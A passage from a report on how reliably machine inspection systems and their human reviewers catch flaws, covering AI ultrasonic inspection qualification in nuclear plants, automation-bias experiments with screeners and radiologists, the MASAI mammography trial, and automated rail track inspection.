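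Engineers often summarise the curve by a90, the flaw size at which the estimated detection rate reaches 90%. In the example, a90 is 3 mm. Because a90 is only an estimate, they also calculate a90/95, which *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026) defines as the upper 95% confidence bound for a90. If that bound is 4 mm, the plant can claim 90% detection with 95% confidence for cracks of 4 mm, but not for cracks of 3 mm. Testing more flaws usually brings a90 and a90/95 closer together. Detecting 29 out of 29 flaws of a single size, as calculated earlier, supports the same claim for that size.

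A missed 1 mm crack matters more the faster it grows. If it takes ten years to become dangerous and inspectors return every two years, they have several more chances to find it. Palisades is a reason not to assume those chances are independent.

Cracks of the same size can also differ in how hard they are to detect. Xia and colleagues had five inspectors examine simulated X-ray images containing 105 cracks, twice each. Differences between cracks affected detection more than differences between inspectors. In an X-ray, tilting a tight crack by a few degrees can make it invisible. A test therefore needs many separate cracks, as well as a range of sizes.

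In an early comparison of AI and human inspectors, Virkkunen, Koskinen and colleagues (*Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, 2019) tested a neural network on 200 ultrasonic images, 86 of which contained cracks. The network found every crack, the smallest of which was 0.9 mm, and raised no false alarms. Three experienced inspectors reached 90% detection only once cracks were 2.7 to 5.6 mm in size, depending on the inspector.

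However, the researchers had made all 86 cracks, and those in the training images, by altering the signals from three physical cracks. A perfect score on 86 independent cracks would have ruled out miss rates of about 3.4% or more, but a perfect score on three would rule out only miss rates of 63% or more. Virkkunen and colleagues call three cracks clearly insufficient, note that a standard for such studies specifies 30, and don't expect the network to work on cracks in general.

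### European guidance for machine learning

In a conventional qualification, engineers test a limited number of especially difficult flaws and use physics to argue that the inspection will also find easier ones. This argument is weaker for a neural network, because its hardest case may be an ordinary crack of a kind that was rare in its training data. *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), a recommended practice from the European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ), therefore expects developers to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning. It suggests that examiners treat flaw types rare in the training data as worst cases.

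Under the guidance, developers train the model on one set of data, monitor its training with a second and evaluate the finished model on a third. It matters that the sets are independent because a model can overfit, meaning it does well on familiar data but fails on new flaws. Developers also have to show that their data covers the range of components and flaws the inspection is meant for and includes enough harmless signals. They have to disclose any use of simulated or altered flaws.

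A conventional qualification has an open trial to validate the procedure and a blind trial to test the inspectors. For machine learning, ENIQ recommends a single blind trial, so that the developer can't adjust the model to the test. To pass, the model might have to detect every flaw at or above a target size. Examiners can also include smaller flaws, which the model doesn't have to find, to see how much margin it has.

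The model must stop learning before the test. After it passes, a company could keep the approved version in service and let a separate copy learn from new inspections, but it could use that copy's results only once the copy was part of a newly qualified version. The guidance does not cover systems that keep learning while in service.

ENIQ also proposes watching for an increase in false alarms as an early warning that a model is failing. Nearly all the metal in an inspection is sound, so a model has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to miss a crack. If it receives unfamiliar data, false alarms should appear before missed cracks. This check is useful because a plant can count false alarms without knowing about any missed cracks, but it assumes that an unreliable model will flag too much.

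### Models tested at a US national laboratory

In 2025, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) tested AI models for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. One was the "Box", a product from the Finnish company Trueflaw that reads ultrasonic scans and lists suspected flaws. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the Box on welds between pipes and nozzles of different metals. These welds need a different model from the one for the head penetrations at Ringhals.

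Most specimens were 12 to 14 inches in outside diameter, one was 36 inches, and two had an extra layer of weld metal on top. Most of the flaws were thermal fatigue cracks running around the pipe, and a few were notches cut by electrical discharge. The laboratory scanned the welds from both sides, using the same procedure that produced the model's training data. This favoured the model, since scans at a plant may differ more from that data. The laboratory left out scans through cast stainless steel because no applicable procedure existed.

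A highly certified inspector then compared every flag with the true locations of the flaws. The model that the laboratory received in April 2025 detected 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies it found 37 of 40. The 95% confidence bounds on the detection rate were about 81% and 99%. Only 44% of its flags marked real flaws, which works out to nearly 50 false alarms.

That count leaves out some of an analyst's work. In one example, the model raised six flags for two flaws. The laboratory counted two as detections and rejected the other four. Three of those marked parts of a flaw that the model had already flagged, and one had no size. An analyst would still have to look at the repeated flags. The laboratory also had too little location information to define exactly how close a flag must be to a flaw to count as a detection, so the results depend partly on the inspector's judgement.

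A newer model, which arrived in the summer, found all the flaws but raised more false alarms. Elen lists the high rate of false alarms as a limitation of these models in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*. If the test contained the same 40 flaws, a perfect score is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%. The improvement amounts to three flaws, and the second test would be even weaker evidence if the developer had learned which ones the first model missed.

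The same project tested research models on other specimens. A neural network was trained on specimen A, a steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 100 mm long. Its results on two other specimens differed greatly from each other.

| Model | Test material | Flaws found | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trueflaw, April 2025 | Pipe-to-nozzle welds | 37 of 40 flaws | Nearly 50 | 42% |
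| Trueflaw, summer 2025 | Pipe-to-nozzle welds | All flaws | More than in April | Not reported |
| Network trained on specimen A | Specimen C, a pipe section with three fatigue cracks | 0 of 128 flawed images | 0 of 352 sound images | 73% |
| Network trained on specimen A | Specimen D, a pipe section with fatigue cracks and saw cuts | 262 of 270 flawed images | 0 of 327 sound images | 99% |
| Anomaly detector trained on specimen A | Specimen D | 268 of 269 flawed images | 183 of 327 sound images | 69% |

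Accuracy is as misleading here as in the earlier examples. The network had 73% accuracy on specimen C without finding any flawed images, while Trueflaw's April model had only 42% accuracy, although it found 37 of 40 flaws. There is no natural way to count the places in a continuous scan that a model correctly classifies as flawless, so the 42% is calculated only from detections, false alarms and misses.

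Specimen C is also a counterexample to ENIQ's early warning. The network failed completely on unfamiliar data without a single false alarm, so a plant that monitored only false alarms would have concluded that the model was working very well. A commercial system is less likely to fail this badly, because the network was a research model with very little training data. Still, the only direct way to detect a silent failure is to test the model on known flaws or have a person re-examine some of the data it passed.

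### EPRI's field trial

EPRI tried Trueflaw's model for head penetrations at a US plant in early 2022 and published the results in a technical brief, *AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (2022). The model marks suspicious regions of the scan, and an analyst decides what they are. EPRI's team worked separately from the company carrying out the official inspection, so neither analysis could influence the other.

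The team began with scans from the plant's previous outage. The model flagged about 5% of the data, and an analyst reviewed the flagged data in four hours instead of nearly three days. Many of the flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on site with three files from that outage and checked it against benchmark data to make sure detection had not got worse. The retrained model flagged 2% of the data.

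The team then used the retrained model on the new scans of all 78 penetrations. It again flagged about 2% of the data, which left 463 feet out of 4.4 miles to review. Review took about four minutes per penetration, or just over five hours in total. About 56% of the flags came from disturbances at the weld or mechanical marks on the tube, which an analyst should look at anyway. Only 13% had no identifiable cause in the metal.

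| EPRI's test | Data | Share flagged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier inspections at a US plant | Scans in which analysts had repeatedly missed or misjudged cracks | 13% | Flagged all flawed regions every time |
| New vessel head | 65 penetrations before they entered service | Under 1% | Tested false alarms only |
| Field trial | 78 penetrations in service | 2% after retraining | Same findings as the official inspection |
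| Mock qualification | Over five times the data a procedure test normally needs | 13% to 59% | Flagged all flawed regions |

The field trial is good evidence that the model saves time, but weaker evidence about what it misses. As in Seattle's permit trial, EPRI compared the model's results with human reviewers' results, not with the true condition of the items.

The first test in the table is more informative about misses because analysts had overlooked those cracks and the model flagged them. Most of those scans used an equipment setup that was rare in the training data. The model flagged a larger share of the data than in the field trial but still found the cracks. ENIQ expects a model to behave this way on unfamiliar input. The mock qualification tested many more kinds of flaw, but a model that flags 59% of the data would catch some flaws by chance. EPRI attributes the 59% to the density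 of flaws in the specimens.

### Backup use and credited use

EPRI says that a procedure with AI needs qualification before a plant can use it for a credited examination, which is one that counts towards the inspections the rules require. If analysts look only at the regions the model flags, the model has to flag every flaw in the qualification test, because the analysts would have no chance to find any it missed.

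EPRI (2025) says that the model needs no qualification for backup use, when qualified analysts do the required inspection without it. A utility can use the model this way to check its contractor's work, estimate how many analysts it will need or decide which penetrations to inspect first. If the model misses a crack, the required inspection can still find it.

ENIQ disagrees and concludes that every use of machine learning in these inspections needs qualification. It considers four arrangements. In the first, the model screens the data separately from the human analysis. In the second, a person examines everything but sees the model's alerts. In the third, the person examines only the flagged regions, and in the fourth, the model works alone. ENIQ calls for qualification even in the first arrangement, where it might seem unnecessary, because the model's results could influence the analysts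 even when the two analyses are meant to be separate.

EPRI's position is reasonable when analysts record their findings before they see the model's output. It is less convincing when analysts study the model's flags on old scans to familiarise themselves with the component before an inspection, a use that EPRI puts in the same category. Overreliance on earlier interpretations was part of what went wrong at Palisades. An analyst who has just seen an old scan with no flags might search the new one less carefully.

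A model used as a backup can also come to replace some human work. EPRI suggests that the model could support the independent second review the industry requires and potentially reduce the number of qualified examiners. Its misses would then affect an examination that the plant depends on. Whether a use needs qualification should depend on what human work it replaces, regardless of what the plant calls it.

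### The first qualified use at Ringhals

Virkkunen (2025), in *Tekoaly tarkastuksissa*, dates the head-penetration model to 2020 and says that in 2021 it found all the flaws in qualification data. Field trials took place in the United States in 2022 and 2023, and the first qualified nuclear inspection followed in 2025. Virkkunen, who is Trueflaw's chief executive, describes the inspection as very difficult, with little data and few flaws available.

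ASNT's *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* dates the first use at Ringhals to 3 June 2025. PR Newswire's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025), published that day, says only that it took place that week. The inspection company was Wesdyne, and the Swedish Qualification Centre issued the qualification. The qualification covers ultrasonic inspection of head penetrations and does not establish the model's fitness for pipe welds or other components.

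Vattenfall, which operates Ringhals, wanted the AI to screen all the data before the analysts saw it. Ringhals had no mock-ups of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the United States, and the Swedish centre reviewed and approved them. The qualification had an open stage and a blind stage. In the blind stage, the model had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could start. The analysts then took their part of the test with both the flags and the complete scans. EPRI Journal quotes EPRI's Leif Esp as saying that everyone who took the test passed.

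None of these accounts gives the number of flaws in the blind test. If there were ten, a perfect score would rule out only miss rates of 26% or more. The analysts' results also can't show how much the AI helped, because there is no report of a comparison group that took the same test without it.

At the first of two consecutive outages, the analysts reviewed all the data themselves because they did not trust the model. Within several days, they were confident that it wasn't missing anything, and at the second outage they used it fully from the start. Since cracks are rare, the analysts and the model would have been agreeing mostly about sound metal during those few days. That is good evidence about false alarms, but weak evidence about misses unless the scans contained a fair number of cracks.

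By August 2026, the model was qualified for the Ringhals 3 and 4 reactors and was supporting inspection oversight at three US plants, according to EPRI Journal. Human analysts still make the final decisions. Fully automated analysis would require changes to the regulations and much more evidence.

### What a pass leaves open

A qualification test is stronger evidence than the building benchmarks described earlier. The examiners know the true condition of the metal, whereas Fuchs and colleagues had to rely on another program's verdicts. The examiners also keep the answers from the developer, fix the pass mark in advance and can refuse approval. At Ringhals, they tested both the software and the analysts who would use it, so the result applies to the inspection as a whole. Nawari and Lawal tested verdicts on roof designs but left out the step that reads the drawings.

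The most obvious doubt is that manufactured cracks may look different from cracks that grew in a reactor over 20 years. For the head-penetration model, the training data contained only cracks that run along the tube, so the developers altered signals to create examples of cracks that run around it. Such a model might learn to detect traces of the editing instead of the crack. In their 2019 experiment, Virkkunen and colleagues guarded against this by copying unflawed metal into some of the images, so that signs of editing no longer indicated a crack.

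This precaution doesn't help if all manufactured cracks have something else in common. Trueflaw made both the software and the physical cracks used in the 2019 experiment, so a model could do well partly because it has learned features particular to one company's cracks. The best check is to test the model on old scans of cracks that grew in service, as EPRI did with scans from the US plant where analysts had overlooked the cracks.

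It is also uncertain whether results from one plant will hold at another. The inspectors at North Anna failed on a weld shape that the standard specimens lacked, and the research network at PNNL had a detection rate of 97% on one specimen and zero on another. The Swedish centre had to decide whether mock-ups from the United States were similar enough to the tubes at Ringhals. A second plant with different tubes, probes or scanning settings would raise the same question. Elen and colleagues plan to study whether models for pipe welds need retraining for each site.

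But retraining creates a new version, and the qualification applies only to the frozen one. In EPRI's field trial, retraining with three files cut the flagged data by 60% within a single outage. In a credited inspection, the plant would have had to requalify the model before using the improved version. Requalification is justified even for such a small change because an update can affect both misses and false alarms, as the two Trueflaw models at PNNL show. EPRI is working on a process for requalifying models whenever the algorithm changes.

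Examiners can test a new version of the software on stored scans in minutes, whereas a human inspector would need days. However, repeated attempts raise the chance of a lucky pass, and the test gradually stops being blind if the developer learns each result. Examiners can prevent this by reserving some flawed specimens for each major update. That requires a steady supply of new specimens, and realistic flaws are expensive to make.

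## Experiments on people who verify a machine's findings

At Ringhals, human analysts still make the final decisions, and city staff do the same for building permits in Seattle and Jacksonville. They can correct a checker's errors only if they notice them. Psychologists have studied how often people notice such errors, mostly with students, airport screeners and radiologists. In some experiments people caught most of what the machine had missed, and in others they did worse than people working without the machine.

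None of these experiments involved engineers or plan reviewers. Airport screeners are probably the closest match, since they decide all day whether items break a rule and rarely find a serious violation.

### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, warned that this could affect searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, write that the miss rate in a simulated baggage search rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

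People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer.

Some of these misses may be slips. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many of the misses disappear if they can correct their answers. Chen and Howe accept this for simple searches but cite experiments with harder searches where letting people correct their answers made no difference. Looking for a defect in a crowded drawing is presumably a hard search.

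Radiologists and US airport screeners show the effect too, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher puts the miss rate in breast screening at 20% to 30% and suggests that the rarity of cancer may explain about half of those misses. The estimate of half is a rough extrapolation from cases chosen for one study.

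Detection gets even worse for the rarest targets. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security and found that players were very poor at detecting items that almost never appeared. A building code has many requirements that applicants hardly ever violate, so a reviewer could be good at finding common violations and still miss most of the rare ones.

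Violations are rarer among the items a checker passes than among all items. In the earlier 1,000-check example, 10% of all items contained a violation, but only 1.2% of the passed items did. People miss the most violations when violations are rare, and a person who re-examines only the passed items is working under that condition. The effect is probably weaker for a reviewer who measures every stair on a list, because the reviewer stops at the end of the list. It should be stronger for site photographs and ultrasonic scans, where the reviewer decides when to stop looking.

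### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to search less for what it left out. It leads to omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong report despite evidence against it. An inspector makes an omission error by overlooking a narrow stair because the checker didn't flag it, and a commission error by rejecting a compliant stair because the checker did. A checker that prints "pass" beside the narrow stair can lead to both errors, since it fails to report the violation and also wrongly reports that the stair complies.

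In the classic experiment, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a basic flight simulator with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid (Aviation Today, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer*, 2000). Students in a simulator are a poor model of professional inspectors, but the experiment showed that adding a good machine to a human check can make the result worse.

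Experience seems to protect people from some commission errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

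### Airport screeners with an automated detector

At some airports, software draws a red frame around any part of an X-ray image that might contain explosives. In most countries, a second screener then searches the bag by hand, but some countries let the screener who views the image dismiss the alarm. The second practice resembles a permit office where reviewers can dismiss a checker's flags.

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger tested 122 professional screeners on simulated X-ray images with three versions of a detector. CASRA, the research centre that ran the study, gives the results in its newsletter, *Science & Security* (2021).

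| Simulated detector | Explosives it flagged | Harmless bags it flagged | Share of its alarms that were real | Share of its alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to those in use at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The share of alarms that screeners followed was about equal to the share that were real, but they often chose the wrong ones. With the first detector, they dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and can look like a harmless organic mass. Together, the screeners and the detector found fewer of these explosives than the detector would have found alone. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have seen many false alarms begin to ignore the true ones.

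The screeners dismissed alarms selectively. They cleared most of the false ones, so the three groups sent similar numbers of harmless bags for a search. They had also learned to recognise the wires and detonators of complete bombs, and found 79% to 88% of these bombs with every version of the detector, even when it found only 21%. People can make up for a machine's misses if they are good at the task themselves. The screeners did worst on bare explosives, where they most needed the detector's help.

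The cry-wolf effect could be stronger at real checkpoints, because so few bags contain explosives. CASRA estimates that 1% to 2% of checkpoint images show real or simulated explosives. At that rate, only about 4% to 8% of the first detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 30% in the experiment. Newer detectors raise fewer false alarms, so the 2020 figures may overstate the problem for current equipment.

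A later experiment tested the effect of alarms that marked the wrong place. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) analysed the results of 99 airport screeners who searched 534 images for bombs, guns and knives. The detector looked only for bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all 32 were on harmless bags. For another, all 32 were on bags that had a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. For a third group, the alarms were split evenly between the two kinds of bag.

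Screeners in groups where some alarms pointed to the wrong part of a knife-containing bag missed more knives, by about eight percentage points. This was statistically a fairly small effect, but at most half of the knife images in any group had a misplaced alarm, so the effect on those images was probably larger. Huegli and colleagues expect a larger effect at real checkpoints, because 24% of their images contained a prohibited item and far fewer real bags do.

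The detector was not meant to find knives. This suggests that, in building review, a false alarm about a door width could make a reviewer less likely to notice a missing smoke alarm, even if the checker has no rule about smoke alarms. Seattle's staff raised a similar concern, that reviewers might look only at the items on the checker's list.

Reassuringly, the screeners in the same experiment found 90% to 93% of the bombs, while the detector flagged 75%. Even if the screeners accepted every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the bombs that the detector missed.

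### Radiologists given wrong advice

Radiologists have been less successful at catching an AI's errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested grade on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

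Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggested grade was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82% and 46% correctly.

These results are often quoted, but they are weak evidence of how many cancers a real system would cause people to miss. The experiment used no AI system, and a wrong grade is not necessarily a missed cancer. The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without advice, so some of the 12 may have been difficult anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

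AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of a commercial AI product that a University of Nottingham team published in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The readers also looked at these images slightly less. They made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was a little shorter. These changes seem too small to explain all of the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI had not marked it.

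False alarms did less damage. In the 14 healthy cases with a wrong mark, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. The AI showed a suspicion score beside each mark, and low scores may have reassured the readers. The study was a small pilot, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, so it can't show how often such errors would occur in ordinary screening.

Such a drop in detection can change whether a pass is worth examining. In the earlier example, where an examination cost $50 and each wrong pass caused $100,000 of harm, examining passes was worth the cost at 80% detection. At 39%, an examination would still prevent about $470 of harm on average if 1.2% of passes were wrong. If only 0.1% were wrong, it would prevent about $40, less than the examination costs.

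Directing attention can also help. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists using AI looked longer at the areas it marked and less at the rest of the breast. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), the 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI on 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. But looking less at unmarked areas can be harmful when the cancer is in one of them.

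### Replacing one of two radiologists

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, so researchers have tested whether AI could replace one of the two. These tests have made mammography the largest source of evidence on reducing human examination.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. According to Lund University, which led the trial, the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial did not test unsupervised use.

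*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers in the two years after screening. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some were visible on the mammogram, while others grew later.

| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
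|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group did at least as well on every measure, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports 44% less screen reading. Headlines about fewer interval cancers are overstated, because the 12% reduction described in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) has a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the results ruled out a larger one. The higher detection rate is better evidence of an improvement, since a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.031).

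MASAI is far stronger evidence than any trial of a building checker, but only part of it applies to building review. Researchers could count missed cancers because they usually cause symptoms or appear at a later screening, whereas a missing fire barrier may stay hidden until there is a fire. Radiologists also look for one disease in standardised images, while a plan reviewer applies thousands of requirements to drawings that every architect lays out differently. In the trial, AI replaced the second of two readers. Many permit offices have only one reviewer for each subject, so replacing that person would leave no human reviewer.

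### How an aid can mislead people and still help

The experiments with wrong advice and the MASAI trial seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues and the Nottingham team measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while MASAI measured the result over all women, most of whom had mammograms that the AI presumably scored sensibly.

Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 75 of 100 violations (all figures here are invented). With a checker, the reviewer confirms 90% of the violations it flags but finds only 40% of those it misses. If the checker flags 85 violations, the reviewer confirms about 76 of them and finds 6 of the other 15, for a total of 82 or 83. Without automation bias, the reviewer might have found 70% of the missed ones, for a total of 87. Automation bias therefore makes the reviewer miss four or five more violations, but the reviewer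 still finds more than when working alone.

If the checker flags only 60 violations, the same reviewer confirms 54 and finds 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70. Alone, the reviewer would have found 75. With these figures, the checker helps only if it detects more than 70% of violations. Even when reviewers find more violations on average with a checker, they can find fewer of some kinds, such as those the checker never detects.

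MASAI also used AI to allocate the radiologists' time, with two readings for mammograms that had high risk scores. Cancer was presumably more common among these, which could reduce the rare-target effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes an editorial in which Wolfe considers a screening population with cancer in 0.4% of cases. If AI removed half of the cases, the rate among the rest would still be at most 0.8%, and Wolfe wonders whether readers would behave as if cancer were much more common. The rare-target effect could be stronger among cases that AI scores as low risk, because readers have even more reason to expect no cancer there.

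### Examining the item first

The most obvious remedy for automation bias is to have people decide before they see the AI's result, as Seattle's reviewers did. But people can still change a correct answer after they see the result.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants gave a diagnosis from X-ray images, saw the AI's output and could then change it. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6.

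The students' average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, but it fell by 3.4 points on images that showed an abnormality, which are the cases that matter most for safety.

Recording a person's first answer at least shows when the AI changed their mind. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the person's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists also gave reasons for their changes. Sometimes the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves.

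This procedure saves the least time because the person still has to examine the whole item. It suits requirements where a missed violation could kill someone, but it would defeat the purpose of a checker whose main benefit is reducing the number of examinations.

### Showing the evidence

Another approach is to show people why the AI reached its verdict. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a test with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers changed 30% of the AI's suggested grades by one category. The radiologists read the images first without the AI, then with it, and finally with both the AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced it.

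The heatmaps reduced automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%, but AuntMinnieEurope also reports that about one in five of the altered suggestions still led to a biased decision. The improvement is uncertain because the study had only two radiologists at each level of experience, and all of them saw the heatmaps last, after reading the same images twice and using the AI once.

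A building checker can offer better evidence than a heatmap. For example, it can report the measured width of a stair and mark where it took the measurement, so that a reviewer can verify the number. It should do this for passes as well as failures, because evidence attached only to failures can help a reviewer dismiss false alarms but doesn't help them catch a stair that the checker misread and passed.

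### Planting known violations

Airports already plant false threats by using software to insert stored pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags, and the screener gets immediate feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes targets more frequent and measures each screener's performance. According to CASRA, about 2% to 4% of images contain a prohibited item when these insertions are included.

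Becker and colleagues had 102 students search images for a letter T among similar shapes. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary images. Adding 50 images with a known T and feedback to every 250 ordinary ones helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary images without raising more false alarms.

The benefit did not extend to other kinds of target. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and planting only Ts did not improve their detection of Os. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this. Students looked at about the same number of objects as before, but they looked first at those resembling the target they had seen most often. Planting only cases of missing smoke alarms is therefore unlikely to help an office's reviewers find more blocked exits.

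The evidence is mixed on whether planted targets improve judgement or only make people report more. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, keeping the workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, the planted targets increased both detections and false alarms, so the readers were no better at telling targets from harmless shapes. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. With only seven pairs of readers in each experiment, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

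*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier comparison of seven remedies for the rare-target effect. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A plan reviewer may reasonably accept a few extra false alarms to find a dangerous violation. But planted targets made up one in six images in Becker and colleagues' first experiment, and a permit office could hardly add that many fake plans. A small number would still be useful for measuring how often reviewers find violations that the checker missed.

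### Re-inspecting a random sample of passes

Random re-inspection estimates how many violations get through, but it doesn't prevent a reviewer from missing them. These experiments did not test whether people search more carefully when they know that someone may re-inspect their work, and an experiment on pilots gives little reason to expect that they would. Mosier, Skitka and Heers made some professional pilots accountable for their performance, and this had no significant effect on their errors. Pilots who felt accountable anyway did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

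If the person re-inspecting a sample knows the checker passed every item in it, automation bias and the rare-target effect will both make the checker look better than it is. One solution is to hide the checker's verdicts and mix the passed items with flagged ones. In the earlier example, 100 random passes would contain about one violation. Adding 50 flagged items would add about 33 more, so the person would find violations in up to 23% of the items instead of 1%. A person has to examine the flagged items anyway, though hiding the flags makes that examination slower. This design follows from the experiments but would still need to be tested.

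### Second reviewers, warnings and limits on workload

In another experiment on automation bias, Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook problems the automation had not reported (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors). Training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, which matter more for safety because they let violations through. Two reviewers who work separately may do better than a crew, but the evidence from rare-target searches is inconsistent.

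Warnings also do little to stop people from accepting a machine's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable.

A firm rule about alarms is more promising. CASRA recommends that screeners send every alarmed bag for a further search if fewer than half of the alarms are real. Screeners then cannot dismiss a true alarm at a glance. A permit office could similarly require reviewers to provide a measurement or cite an exemption before dismissing a flag. The rule is feasible only if there are few false alarms. Airports could handle alarms on about 5% of bags without extra staff, according to simulations that CASRA cites, but 20% would be impractical.

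There is less evidence for limits on working time. European rules require airport screeners to break for at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. Huegli and colleagues followed this rule in their experiment but did not compare it with longer shifts. Extra time also does not guarantee a better search. Becker and colleagues cite failed attempts to reduce the rare-target effect by delaying people's answers or showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at.

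Limiting the number of flags may be more useful than slowing people down. In the Nottingham study, readers took a median of 25 seconds on mammograms without AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. A plan reviewer with a fixed number of hours may take the extra time from the parts of the drawing that the checker did not flag. But making the checker less sensitive to reduce flags will also make it miss more problems, and people are worse at catching misses than false alarms. Correcting the rules that cause the most false alarms avoids this trade-off.

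## Records from service: automated track inspection on US railways

The experiments on screeners and radiologists were short, but inspection programmes run for years, on equipment that wears out and needs repair. US railways have records of what automated track inspection found in service. They began testing it alongside reduced human inspection in 2018. In December 2025, the federal regulator allowed railways that meet certain conditions to inspect busy lines visually once a week instead of twice.

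Automated track inspection is a form of measurement and doesn't have to involve a learned model. A sensor measures the distance between two rails and software compares it with a fixed limit, much as a building checker compares a door's width with 32 inches. It is relevant to this report because a regulator has let a machine replace part of a required human inspection.

### What the system measures

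According to the Association of American Railroads' *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025), lasers and cameras on locomotives or rail cars inspect the track at normal train speeds. They measure the track's geometry, the position of the rails in three dimensions. This includes gauge, the distance between the rails; alignment, how far a rail strays sideways from its proper line; profile, how far it strays up or down; and cross-level, the difference in height between the rails.

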